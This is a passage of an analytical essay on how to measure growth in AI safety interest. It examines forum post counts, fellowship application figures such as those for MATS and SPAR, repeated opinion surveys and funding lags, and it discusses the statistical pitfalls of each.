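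In late 2018, the EA Forum moved to software based on LessWrong's. Activity, which had been stable, then began to grow. The new site may have contributed, but so did the growth of the movement, and their effects are hard to separate. AI's share of posts is less sensitive to such changes than the number of AI posts, but changes to the site can still affect it. In early 2023, the Forum's team moved discussions about the community off the front page, which may have discouraged people from writing them and so raised the share of every other topic.

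#### Tags

Both sites introduced tags in 2020, so any tag on an older post was added later. If volunteers tagged the famous old posts and skipped the obscure ones, a count by tag will be too low for the early years.

People also use more tags than they used to. The average EA Forum post from September 2014 has 1.6 topics, compared with 3.9 for June 2023. The effect on a topic's apparent popularity is easy to calculate:

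share of posts with the topic = topics per post × the topic's share of all tags

A topic that always made up 5% of tags would have appeared on 8% of posts in 2014 and 19.5% in 2023, because the average post had more tags. Tag names also change. The EA Forum's "AI risk" tag peaked in mid-2022 and was then replaced by "AI safety", so counting only "AI risk" would show a collapse, and counting only "AI safety" would exaggerate the growth.

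#### AI-written text

During 2025, submissions of new content to LessWrong more than tripled, and much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text. *Raemon's Shortform* described 10 to 20 new users a day who submitted posts that looked AI-written, about something they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. If each sent one post, publishing them all would have added 300 to 600 posts a month and made LessWrong seem 40% to 80% more active than it did in November 2025, when 748 posts appeared. The moderators reject such posts, so they are absent from the public data.

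*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, from March 2025, barred first-time writers from using any AI-written text. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, moderators enforced the rules unevenly on established users until March 2026, when the site extended automatic rejection to them and made its detector stricter. A fall in posts in spring 2026 could therefore come from the filter alone.

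The EA Forum chose to label AI-written text instead of banning it. It first asked authors to disclose such text, in May 2026, then switched to automatic labels in July because some authors disclosed too much and others too little (Tremlett and Francis, 2026, *EA Forum LLM-use policy*). The number of labelled posts may therefore have changed in July even if AI use didn't. The policy doesn't cover older posts, so the labels can't be used to correct the counts for earlier years.

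These differences make it risky to use one forum's count to check the other's after March 2026. An increase in AI-written posts might raise the EA Forum's count but not LessWrong's.

### Authors, comments and votes

In the May 2026 download, the five most prolific LessWrong authors account for 4,401 posts, nearly a tenth of the total. If one of them posts nothing for a year, the count of posts can fall noticeably while the count of authors falls by only one.

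A writing program can have the same effect. In November 2025, Lightcone hosted Inkhaven, a residency whose 41 participants had to publish every day. They wrote 212 of that month's 748 posts on LessWrong. The program could have added at most 41 distinct authors. Participants wrote on a wide range of subjects, so the program may also have lowered AI's share of posts.

Author counts have smaller errors. One of LessWrong's most prolific writers appeared in the 2018 charts under two accounts, and 3.3% of the posts in the May 2026 download have no author. Organizations also post under shared accounts. The most prolific account on the EA Forum in 2023 was EA Japan, whose posts were probably mostly translations.

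Comments are a worse guide to growth than posts because people comment most when they disagree. Posts on the EA Forum peaked in August 2022, when the philosopher William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*. Comments peaked that November, when FTX, a major funder of effective altruism, collapsed.

About 400 people comment on LessWrong in a typical week, and they write 1,000 to 2,000 comments in total, according to a 2024 reply to *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters*. An argument among a few dozen people can noticeably change the weekly total.

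Scores are the least reliable measure over long periods because the relaunched LessWrong gives more weight to votes from users with more karma (accumulated points). If 20 people each add one point to a post, it scores 20, but if their votes later count double, an equally popular post scores 40. In the discussion of *History of LessWrong*, a member of the LessWrong team suggested using the number of votes instead, which avoids this inflation but treats votes for and against a post alike. The vote counts also had a false spike, caused by an error in importing old data.

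The main advantage of forum data is speed. AI posts on LessWrong jumped in the same month as the essay and the new models that the team thought were responsible, whereas safety's share of conference papers didn't jump until 2024. But someone can write a post about GPT-4 in an evening and never return to the subject. A stricter measure would count only authors who were still posting about AI safety a year later, though it couldn't cover the most recent year.

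### A hand-built list of events

Another approach is to list notable events by hand instead of counting everything on a site. A genealogy of AI safety posted on LessWrong in 2026 contains 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including foundings, papers, grants and public commitments. Each entry has a year, an actor, a research direction, a source and a rating of the compiler's confidence.

Excluding grants and investments, the list has 9 events for 2005–2013 and 82 for 2024 to mid-2026. The compiler warns against reading this as growth, because the yearly counts reflect how thoroughly events were collected. The recent entries come from a detailed search of original announcements, while the early ones rely more on retrospectives, which leave out minor events.

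This list has 24 organizations founded in 2024, more than in any other year. This only weakly supports the organization counts, because the compiler found new organizations through an EA Forum analysis of field growth, very likely McAleese's. The fall to 7 in 2025 may be partly due to months missing from that list.

Converting the events to shares doesn't remove the problem. Foundational and strategic work makes up 67% of events up to 2013 and 6% from 2024 on, but the first figure is six events out of nine. Finding a few more technical papers from the early years would lower it a lot.

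The list is more useful for finding when a line of research first appeared and for choosing dates to test in other series. It can't show when that research ended. For example, its last event for reward modeling, which trains a system to predict what people prefer, is from 2017, but the number of preprints on that topic and its successors was still rising in 2025.

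## Reading application and intake numbers from training programs

Applying to a training program can take days, so applications are better evidence of how many people want to work on AI safety than forum posts are. BlueDot Impact offers introductory courses. SPAR, which the nonprofit Kairos runs, matches people with mentors for three months of part-time remote research. AI Safety Camp is also online and unpaid. A commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* thought it was "more like an early educational program" than MATS. MATS and the Anthropic Fellows program pay people to do research in person.

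Applications are the better measure of interest, because a program's capacity limits its intake. A program with 100 places admits about 100 people whether 500 or 5,000 apply, and its intake rises when it gets more money, mentors or office space. Researchers can therefore use a jump in applications to date a change in interest, but a jump in intake is more likely to reflect a funding decision. Intake probably follows applications more closely at BlueDot, because adding places to an online course is cheap.

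### MATS, cohort by cohort

MATS has published the number of completed applications for five cohorts. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues count that winter's cohort as the fifth, and cohort 10.0 ran in summer 2026. At two cohorts a year, the sixth through ninth would have run from summer 2024 to winter 2025-26.

| Cohort | Season | Completed applications | Change from previous cohort | Change from same season a year earlier |
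|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – | – |
| 7.0 | Winter 2024–25 | 878 | −26% | – |
| 8.0 | Summer 2025 | 1,454 | +66% | +23% |
| 9.0 | Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | −11% | +48% |
| 10.0 | Summer 2026 | 2,210 | +71% | +52% |

Summer cohorts get more applications than winter ones, probably because students are free then, so comparing each cohort with the one before would make interest in AI safety appear to fall sharply every winter and rise sharply every summer. Comparing summer with summer and winter with winter removes most of this effect and shows a rise every time. Adding each summer cohort's applications to the following winter's also works. The first pair totals 2,062 applications and the second 2,750, an increase of 33%.

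Cohorts are named for the season when the research happens, not when people applied. Applications for summer 2026 closed on 18 January, according to MATS, so the record total can't be a reaction to the news about Claude Mythos Preview in April.

### Growth of 1.8 times a year

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd wrote that fellowship applications were growing 1.8-fold a year, well above any of the same-season increases. Much of the difference may be due to the longer period his figure covers. MATS first took open applications in summer 2022, when it accepted 33% of applicants. If that cohort was no larger than the 63 scholars of winter 2023–24, at most about 190 people applied. Growth from 190 to 1,454 in three years averages 97% a year, although applications grew only 23% in the last of those years.

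Kidd soon gave a lower estimate of 1.4 to 1.7 times a year, "depending upon how you slice it", in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast from shortly before the January 2026 deadline. The estimate for mentor applications also fell, from 2.2 times a year to about 1.5. Growth measured over several years can't slow that much in a few months, so Kidd probably used different periods or counted different applicants.

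The acceptance rate depends heavily on which applicants are counted, because many people submit a first form and never finish the later stages. For summer 2025, Kidd reported that MATS accepted 4.3% of first-stage applicants, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows in that cohort. At a 4.3% acceptance rate, that implies about 2,280 first-stage applicants, but 98 is 6.7% of the 1,454 applicants in the table. So the table counts only people who completed every stage and excludes about 800 others who started but didn't finish.

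The 2026 figure of 2,210 "completed" applications seems to count applicants at an earlier stage than the 2025 figure does. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* starts with 2,203 people who submitted the first form, after removing seven duplicates. Only 804 of them reached the stage where applicants choose mentors, and 126 received offers. The 2,210 must therefore include many people who never got as far as the finishers of 2025. First-stage applications fell by about 3% from an estimated 2,280 a year earlier.

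That comparison isn't exact either. If MATS accepted more than 98 people in 2025 and some declined, even more people had applied that year. The 2026 form was also shorter, which probably attracted more applicants. The 52% rise is therefore too uncertain to use as evidence that interest surged in early 2026, and the earlier rises of 23% and 48% are safer to use.

Acceptance rates have the same problem. MATS made offers to 5.7% of first-stage applicants in 2026, which makes admission look slightly easier than in 2025 if the 2025 rate was 4.3%, but harder if it was 7%. From 2022 to 2025, the rate fell almost eightfold using the lower figure and almost fivefold using the higher one. Either way, applications have grown much faster than places.

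### Why capacity grew more slowly

MATS grew about 29% a year, from 63 scholars in winter 2023–24 to 98 fellows in summer 2025 and about 120 in summer 2026. For the whole field, Kidd compares applications, growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, with the number of researchers working in the field, growing by a factor of 1.25.

If staff numbers grow by 25% a year, the number of new positions does too. If applications grow 1.8 times a year, applicants per new position would rise by 44% a year and triple in three years. If applications grow only 1.4 times a year, the ratio would rise by 12% a year and take almost ten years to triple. The 25% is also uncertain, because Kidd took it from McAleese's constant-size staff estimates. Applications are therefore probably growing faster than new positions, but nobody knows how fast the gap is widening.

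The gap between applications and intake doesn't show what limits intake. A shortage of willing mentors can't be the whole explanation, since 115 people applied to mentor at MATS in summer 2025 and only 57 mentors took part. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for the winter 2026 program. It may lack the money or staff for more mentors, or it may think most applicants wouldn't be good mentors.

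Kidd sees another bottleneck in hiring. Managers at safety organizations have told MATS that they have money and open roles but can't find people who meet their bar, especially people who could soon lead a team. Kidd also thinks the field has too few founders. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* disagreed, arguing that large organizations such as Anthropic and DeepMind can already absorb "tons of talent". Kidd, who runs a training program and helped build it, has an interest in this argument. But the commenter's point doesn't contradict the hiring managers, because an organization can have room for hundreds of people and still reject most applicants.

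If the hiring bar is the constraint, the number of *strong* applicants is what matters. When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, which suggests there were too few places at the time. It is less clear whether the larger pools since then have produced better fellows. Kidd said that measures of fellows' technical ability, including mentor ratings, had consistently increased, whereas a LessWrong commenter thought the typical participant had got worse. MATS (2026) found almost no change, with mentors' average ratings between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in every cohort from MATS 6.0 to MATS 9.0. However, mentors may grade fellows against their current peers, which would hide an improvement or a decline.

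### SPAR and BlueDot

SPAR grew faster than MATS. Its capacity rose from 46 projects in spring 2025 to more than 80 that autumn and more than 130 in spring 2026, according to SPAR. Applications, a measure of interest, also rose. Kairos (2026) reports 6,000 for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people.

A comment on a SPAR announcement corrects another application count to 1,500 but doesn't name the round, which was probably autumn 2025. An applicant put that round's acceptance rate at about 18%, which would mean about 270 places. SPAR had planned for more than 200. If the count is for that round and the acceptance rate is right, applications quadrupled in a year while places roughly doubled.

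Kairos says many of the new applications seem to be lower quality, and the number of good ones has also grown, but less quickly. Many applicants said that recent events such as Claude Mythos had triggered their interest. Their answers are more direct evidence of a cause than a jump in the series alone, although people may name the latest news when their interest began earlier. SPAR also added biosecurity projects in spring 2026, so some of its newer applicants may not be interested in AI safety.

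BlueDot's history is harder to turn into a yearly series because its figures could be yearly counts, running totals or a mix. BlueDot Impact lists 400 participants for its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and "over 10,000" in 2026. If only the last number is a running total, BlueDot trained 4,800 people up to 2024 and at least 5,200 in 2025 and 2026 together, which could mean that growth stopped. If every number is a running total, it trained 2,600 people in 2024 and at least 6,500 over the next two years. If every number is yearly, it trained more than 10,000 people in 2026 alone. The totals also include biosecurity courses.

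Kidd believed that BlueDot's applications were growing by about 370% a year and attributed this to excellent marketing. Readers can't check that rate against the number of people BlueDot trained, because BlueDot may not admit everyone who applies.

### People who apply more than once

About 26% of applicants for MATS's summer 2026 cohort said they had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants as candidates for a place, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. So the repeat applicants in the total include strong candidates, but they aren't new to the field.

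Rejected applicants may apply again, so total applications can rise because a program has too few places. If only 10% of applicants in summer 2025 had applied before, the number of first-time applicants would have grown by 25%, from about 1,310 to 1,633 in summer 2026, while the totals in the table rose 52%. MATS hasn't published the share of repeat applicants for earlier cohorts, so the true increase in first-time applicants is unknown. People who applied twice to the same cohort matter much less, since there were never more than 24 of them.

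People also apply to several programs at once. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes how one person applied to seven and received three offers. Adding up the programs' figures would count this person as seven applicants and three admissions. The applicant recommended polishing the MATS application first because most fellowships ask similar questions. One of the seven, Astra, accepts the same references and coding test score as MATS. Each new fellowship can therefore add applications to the field's total without attracting anyone new.

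SPAR applicants can also apply to several projects in the same round. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. It recommends applying to lots of projects. If people follow that advice, project applications will rise even if the number of applicants doesn't.

### Changes that make applying easier or more attractive

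The person who applied to seven programs spent four hours on MATS's general application for winter 2025–26 and another 13 on applications to particular mentors. For summer 2026, MATS shortened the general form so that most people could finish it in one to two hours, and only those who passed the early stages applied to mentors. More people will complete a short form, including some who are only mildly interested.

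A change to the application form can also distort the record of who applies. In the table MATS published, the share of applicants with doctoral-level education falls from 28% in cohort 9.0 to 8% in cohort 10.0. But the education shares for cohort 10.0 add up to only 75%, and the missing quarter could include many applicants at that level.

Pay probably explains little of MATS's recent growth. Rocket and colleagues report that the stipend fell from $40 to $30 an hour before the winter 2023–24 cohort, which is about $5,200 a month at 40 hours a week. MATS offered $5,000 a month for autumn 2026, plus housing, meals and travel. The stipend could still become more attractive if other jobs became harder to find.

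Advertising is a more likely cause. Kidd said around the turn of 2026 that MATS had only just started to advertise, by sponsoring podcasts and the NeurIPS conference. Earlier, MATS had aimed its advertising at AI safety student groups. A campaign can raise applications without raising interest, by reaching people who already wanted to work on AI safety but hadn't heard of the program.

AI can also write much of an application. MATS's *Autumn 2026* bans this unless a particular test allows it, but MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* found that a detector flagged at least one answer as AI-written in 37% of the 2026 applications it checked. Removing those 772 applicants would leave about 1,430, close to the 1,454 of summer 2025. That wouldn't be a fair correction, since some people in 2025 surely used AI too, and the detector can wrongly flag people who used AI only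 to improve their English. Someone who gets help from a chatbot may also want the job as much as anyone else, but AI makes applying less work, especially to a fifth or sixth program.

### Three MATS cohorts a year

MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three in 2026. Applications for its first autumn cohort closed on 7 June, less than five months after the summer deadline, so people rejected in spring could reapply almost immediately.

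Suppose 3,000 people want to join MATS each year and half apply to each of two cohorts. If MATS adds a third cohort and people spread out evenly, applications per cohort fall by a third, from 1,500 to 1,000. If enough people reapply to keep every cohort at 1,500, the yearly total rises by half, from 3,000 to 4,500. Yet the number of people who want to join is the same in both cases. The autumn cohort also has no earlier autumn cohort for comparison, and it added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organizations, which may attract different people.

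### Building a comparable series

The best basic unit is the number of different people who submitted an initial application form to a program in the past 12 months. This removes seasonal swings and avoids counting anyone twice when a program adds a cohort. Each application should be dated by its deadline, not by when the program runs. Someone who applies again a year later should be counted again, in a separate column from first-time applicants. The Association of American Medical Colleges has figures for first-time and repeat applicants to US medical schools going back to 1980.

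A total across programs should also separate growth in existing programs from the arrival of new ones. The Common App, a shared application system for US colleges, publishes figures for returning members only at points during the season, while its *End of Season Report 24-25* covers every college active in each year. Someone compiling AI safety figures could follow MATS and SPAR as one fixed group and add newer fellowships in a second series.

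Offers, places and mentors belong in separate columns, with notes on any change in the application form, stipend, advertising or subjects. To find out whether the number of strong applicants grew, a program would need to score a sample from each year against the same standard, without telling the reviewers which year each application came from. MATS would have to go back to its old applications for this, because its current scoring system began with cohort 10.0.

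Only shared records can show how many people apply to several programs. Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a database of applicants and participants that could eventually support a single application for many research programs. If that happens, the number of applications will probably jump, because applying to another program will take almost no extra work. The database could still be used to count people, although anyone can opt out.

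## Using repeated surveys to date a change in priorities

Unlike application data, surveys include people who care about AI safety but never apply for anything. Asking the same question every few years produces a time series of respondents' opinions.

Most of these surveys are repeated cross-sections, in which the organizers put the same question each time to whoever responds that year. The average rating of AI risk may therefore rise simply because different people answered. A panel follows the same people, so if the average rises among those who answered both times, some of them must have changed their answers.

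### The Effective Altruism Survey

The longest series on AI risk as a priority comes from the Effective Altruism Survey, now run by the research organization Rethink Priorities. Since 2015, the survey has used a five-point scale for rating causes, on which 4 means a near-top priority and 5 the top priority. The 2014 survey offered only two answers per cause, so it can't be added to the series.

The organizers skipped 2016, 2021 and 2025, and in the winter of 2023–24 they ran only a small supplementary survey. They planned the next full survey for 2026. For every survey, the table gives the number of people who stated their gender as the measure of sample size.

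| Survey | People who stated their gender | Ratings of AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,911 | Well below global poverty, the clear leader |
| 2017 | 1,160 | Higher than in 2015 |
| 2018 | 2,651 | Average between 3 and 4; 31–48% chose 4 or 5 |
| 2019 | 2,111 | Third-highest average; 44–49% chose 4 or 5 |
| 2020 | 1,621 | About level with cause prioritization research, behind global poverty |
| 2022 | 3,245 | One of the two highest, with global poverty |
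| 2024 | 1,916 | Average just below 4; about 70% chose 4 or 5 |

The 2017 figure may understate that year's sample. People who had taken an earlier survey could fill in a shorter version about their donations (McGeoch and Hurford, 2017).

The share of respondents who rated AI risk a top or near-top priority rose by more than 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2024. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* describes a general rise across causes from 2015 that peaked around 2020, after which climate change, mental health, nuclear security and others lost ground. Only AI risk and animal welfare have risen steadily throughout.

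When ratings rise for nearly every cause, respondents may just be giving higher ratings in general. Comparing AI risk with the average of the other causes is therefore safer for the years up to 2020. This comparison matters less after 2022, when only AI risk and animal welfare rose.

The survey report suggests that the Covid-19 pandemic, the war in Ukraine and plentiful funding contributed to the 2020 peak. But Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, so it can't explain ratings from 2020. An earlier analysis by the same team found that ratings of nuclear security rose markedly between 2020 and 2022, whereas the later one found that they fell after 2020. The date of the peak is therefore uncertain for at least one cause area, and listing plausible events doesn't make it more certain.

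### When the average rises but nobody changes their mind

People highly engaged in effective altruism give AI risk higher ratings than less engaged people do. Suppose the first group always rates it 4.2 and the second always rates it 3.2. If the highly engaged make up 40% of respondents in one survey and 60% in the next, a composition effect raises the average from 3.6 to 3.8, although neither group has changed its view.

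With two groups, the change in the average splits exactly into two parts:

change in average = within-group part + composition part

within-group part = (mean share of group A × change in A's rating) + (mean share of group B × change in B's rating)

composition part = change in A's share × mean gap between A's and B's ratings

Each "mean" is the midpoint of the two surveys, which avoids having to choose one survey as the standard. In this invented example, both kinds of change happen at once:

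| | First survey | Second survey | Mean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share highly engaged | 40% | 60% | 50% | +20 points |
| Their rating of AI risk | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.15 | +0.3 |
| Share less engaged | 60% | 40% | 50% | −20 points |
| Their rating of AI risk | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.05 | +0.1 |
| Average of everyone | 3.40 | 3.82 | – | +0.42 |

The within-group part is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. The composition part is 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22. More than half of the rise comes from the change in who answered.

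The share of highly engaged respondents also grew in the real survey, from 44% in 2019 to 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022. By the formula, that 11-point increase would raise the average rating by 0.11 if highly engaged respondents rated AI risk one point higher than the others did, and by less if the gap was smaller. Ratings also rose within both groups over those years, so the changing mix can't fully explain the increase.

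Changes in respondents' engagement seem to explain none of the rise after 2022. In the 2024 survey, 42.4% of highly engaged respondents said that their main way of doing good was full-time work on an important cause, compared with 11.7% of less engaged respondents and 28.7% of all respondents. These figures imply that about 55% of respondents were highly engaged, the same share as in 2022. This check isn't possible for the surveys before 2019, which didn't measure engagement.

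But the formula can't show whether individuals changed their minds. Someone may join the movement because of global poverty, become more involved and then come to worry about AI. If this person's rating moves from the less engaged group's average to the highly engaged group's, the formula counts the change as composition. The opposite error can occur if less engaged people who doubt the importance of AI stop answering, because their group's average then rises and the formula counts the rise as a within-group change.

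In 2019, differing views about causes were the second most common reason respondents gave for losing interest in effective altruism. The 2024 sample was about 40% smaller than the 2022 sample, so departures could have affected the average even if the share of highly engaged people stayed the same.

### Following the same people

An analysis on the EA Forum used anonymized email addresses to match 184 people who took both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Of these, 36 raised AI risk to a top or near-top priority and 7 lowered it from that level. If moves in the two directions had been equally likely, a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance. So some of the early rise came from people changing their minds before GPT-3 or ChatGPT existed.

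But the 184 were less than a tenth of the 2015 respondents, and people who fill in the same long survey twice are probably more involved than average. If involvement makes people more concerned about AI, the matched group would overstate the shift in the whole movement.

Asking people to recall their earlier views is a cheaper substitute for a panel. In Rethink Charity's 2019 survey, 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining the movement. More than half of those had moved away from global poverty, and about the same share had moved toward causes that affect the long-term future, including AI. But the survey missed people who had left the movement, and those who stayed may have misremembered their earlier views.

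The 2022 and 2024 surveys provide a much larger panel. Published counts suggest that the organizers matched about 730 of the roughly 3,200 respondents from 2022 to 2024 responses. They used these matches to answer a reader who thought the share of left-wing respondents was falling because people were leaving the movement. Left-wing respondents had dropped out of the survey only slightly more often than center-left ones (77% against 73%). Among those who answered both times, 27% had moved from left to center-left. The same records could show how many people changed their rating of AI risk.

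### Machine learning researchers

The best series on opinion outside the movement comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys researchers who recently published at leading AI venues. Respondents are asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with now, with five answers from "much less" to "much more".

| Survey | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | Want safety research prioritized more |
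|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 49% |
| Summer 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

The last column combines "more" and "much more". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) kept almost all of the 2016 questions and again contacted authors from NeurIPS and ICML. Grace, Stewart and colleagues added four venues for the 2023 survey and say this made no notable difference to opinions (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Only 1,329 people answered the safety question that year because, to keep the survey short, the organizers gave many questions to only a random subset of respondents.

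Most of the measured rise came before ChatGPT. The 20-point increase between 2016 and 2022 is far larger than sampling error. The further 1-point increase by 2023 could be sampling error, since the margin of error for the 2023 figure alone is about 2.5 points.

In the same surveys, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of this moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the first two surveys, then fell to 2047 in 2023. Researchers' support for safety work therefore rose well before they began to expect such machines much sooner. This counts against the idea that shorter forecasts caused the rise, though earlier progress in AI could still have contributed to it.

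The question asks about priority relative to the present, so the result can stay flat even when researchers' priorities change. Safety received far more public attention in October 2023 than in summer 2022. If society was already doing more and 70% still wanted an increase, researchers may have wanted more total effort than before. Researchers can also say that a subject deserves more work without working on it themselves. Safety's share of papers at the large machine learning conferences was still only 1.5% in 2023, years after opinion had shifted.

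These surveys are also repeated cross-sections. Someone who published at NeurIPS in 2015 may have left research by 2022, and many authors contacted in 2022 were new to the field. The rise could therefore come from new researchers who already supported safety work, rather than from established researchers changing their minds.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as forthcoming in October 2025. A newer survey by other researchers can't replace those results. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Someone could support that without wanting more safety research, or want more safety research without supporting a slowdown or stop.

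### Who chooses to answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't reply. If those who worry about AI were more likely to answer, the results overstate concern. To limit this bias, AI Impacts offered payment, sent reminders and described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress.

Another of its questions helps bound the error. In that question, 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, removing them would lower the 2023 figure only from 70% to about 67%, still far above the 2016 result. This check can't rule out a milder bias among people with less interest in the subject.

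A constant bias distorts the dating of a change less than one that varies between surveys. Suppose 60% of researchers want more safety research at the time of each of two surveys. If they are 25% more likely than other researchers to answer the first survey, it will show 65% support. If both groups are equally likely to answer the second, support will seem to fall by five points even though nobody changed their mind.

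The Effective Altruism Survey has no membership list to sample from, so its results depend on where people hear about it. In *EA Survey 2018 Series*, Whetstone and Hurford thank the blogger Scott Alexander and 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, among others, for helping to distribute it. People who became involved through 80,000 Hours tended to rate AI risk higher than others did. If the organization promoted one survey more heavily than the last, the average rating could rise for that reason alone. The organizers can check for this by comparing people who arrived through the same link in each year.

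LessWrong readers are another group whose turnout matters. In 2019, the odds that a LessWrong member would rate AI risk a top priority were 2.5 times those of a nonmember, after Rethink Charity adjusted for other characteristics. LessWrong also runs its own community survey, but one edition received only 552 answers to its question about age. In a random sample of that size, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about four points, and the difference between two such surveys has a margin of about six. Readers also choose whether to take part, which adds error that those margins don't include.

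### Changes in the question

Small changes in survey wording can make priorities appear to shift when they haven't. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a separate 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, in which 68% wanted AI safety prioritized more. It compares this with 47% in a 2016 survey, slightly below the figure AI Impacts gives for that survey. If the questions were comparable, most of the rise would have happened by 2019, before GPT-3. But the two surveys defined AI safety differently, which the paper notes may explain some of the difference.

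The format of a survey question can change which cause appears to be the top priority. When people could give several causes top priority in the 2019 Effective Altruism Survey, global poverty came first and climate change came second, narrowly ahead of AI risk. When the same people had to choose one broad area, 41% chose the long-term future, more than chose global poverty. Comparing one format from 2018 with the other from 2019 could therefore suggest a large change in priorities even if there was none.

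Average ratings avoid some of this trouble because people rate each cause separately, but they still depend on how people read each item. In December 2024, while that year's survey was open, a reader pointed out that "mental health" could mean either a cause to support or help for members of the movement. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) records that the organizers then added a clarification. That year's average for mental health thus mixes answers to two versions of the item, and part of its fall since 2022 could come from the new wording.

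The supplementary survey can't fill the gap between 2022 and 2024 either, because its categories differed from those used in 2024. About 600 respondents divided the movement's resources among causes, giving an average of 23% to AI risk and 16% to other existential risks. In 2024, respondents gave 35% to a single category for long-term causes, which included global catastrophic risks. The apparent fall from a combined 39% to 35% therefore doesn't contradict the rise in the average rating of AI risk between the full surveys.

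### How closely a survey can date a change

Two surveys can show that opinion changed between them, but not when. Suppose the average rating of AI risk is 3.6 at the end of 2022 and 3.9 at the end of 2024. It might have jumped in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, or risen a little every month. It might also have reached 4.1 in 2023 and then fallen. Surveying more people on the same two dates wouldn't show which of these happened.

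The 2022 Effective Altruism Survey was open in November and December, and the next one came two years later. The release of GPT-4, the letter calling for a pause and the summit at Bletchley Park all fall in between, so the survey can't show which of them mattered. The AI Impacts series has a six-year gap before its 2022 survey, during which GPT-3 was released, Anthropic was founded and the Future Fund opened.

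Response dates can sometimes narrow the range of dates when priorities could have changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the Effective Altruism Survey was open, so the organizers could compare answers from just before and just after. However, people who answer in the first week may be more engaged than those who wait for a reminder, and FTX collapsed that same month. The comparison would need to adjust for engagement and for how each person heard about the survey.

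More frequent surveys help only if they can detect small changes. For a rating, the margin of error for the change between two equally large surveys is approximately

margin = 1.96 × s × √(2 × (1 − r) / n)

Here, n is the number of people in each survey, s is the standard deviation (how widely their ratings are spread), and r is the correlation between a person's two answers. If each survey asks 500 different people, r is zero, and with s at 1 the margin is 0.12 points. In a panel of the same size with a correlation of 0.8, the margin falls to 0.06 because lasting differences between people cancel out. But if concern rises steadily by 0.2 points a year, neither design can detect one month's change, which is less than 0.02 points.

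A monthly panel can therefore date a sudden jump much better than a gradual rise, provided it repeats the relevant question every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes LEAP, a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters that answers new questions each month. In April and May 2026, its organizers repeated a question from summer 2025 and found that members expected AI to have a larger impact than they had before. With only two readings about nine months apart, the organizers couldn't tell in which month expectations changed.

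## How long a decision takes to show up

A change in priorities takes time to turn into grants, staff and papers. This lag, the time between a cause and its effect on a series, differs from a reporting delay, which is the time between an event and its entry in a database. Waiting a year or two before compiling the data removes most reporting delays but not the lag.

Safety's share of papers at the three large machine learning conferences nearly tripled in 2024. The cause could date from 2023, 2022 or earlier, depending on how long each step from decision to paper took.

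### From first conversation to payment

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how long most of the early steps take. An investigator first talks to a possible grantee and checks that senior colleagues are interested. The investigation typically takes one to three months, or four to six for complex and multi-year grants. Senior staff then usually decide within one to two weeks. If they approve, Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to a partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which does the legal checks and pays the grant.

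At Coefficient Giving, the median wait between approval and payment in 2024 was 22 days for US nonprofits and for individuals, 40 for nonprofits abroad, 50 for US universities and 76 for universities abroad. It counts these days from conditional approval in one place and from formal approval in another, so the wait after the internal decision may be somewhat longer. An ordinary grant takes about two to six months from the start of the investigation to payment, and a complex one takes about five to nine.

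The date of internal approval is the best date for the decision, since more than 99.5% of approved grants go ahead. Payment dates would make a funder seem to slow down if it merely shifted money from American nonprofits to foreign universities.

Applicants to open calls have had similar waits. Open Philanthropy's team for building capacity on global catastrophic risks aimed to answer most applications within eight weeks. Even in urgent cases, Open Philanthropy generally needed at least five business days to pay.

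Coefficient Giving sped up its grantmaking in 2026. It shortened its investigations and cut some steps, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him start an institute. The funder chose that example to show how fast it can be, and it hasn't published new medians.

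Outsiders learn about a grant even later, because Coefficient Giving typically takes up to a few months after approval to add it to the database. If an investigation starts in September, the approval may come in January and the database entry in April. A copy of the database downloaded at the end of December would omit that grant, even though staff had nearly decided to make it.

### From money to researchers

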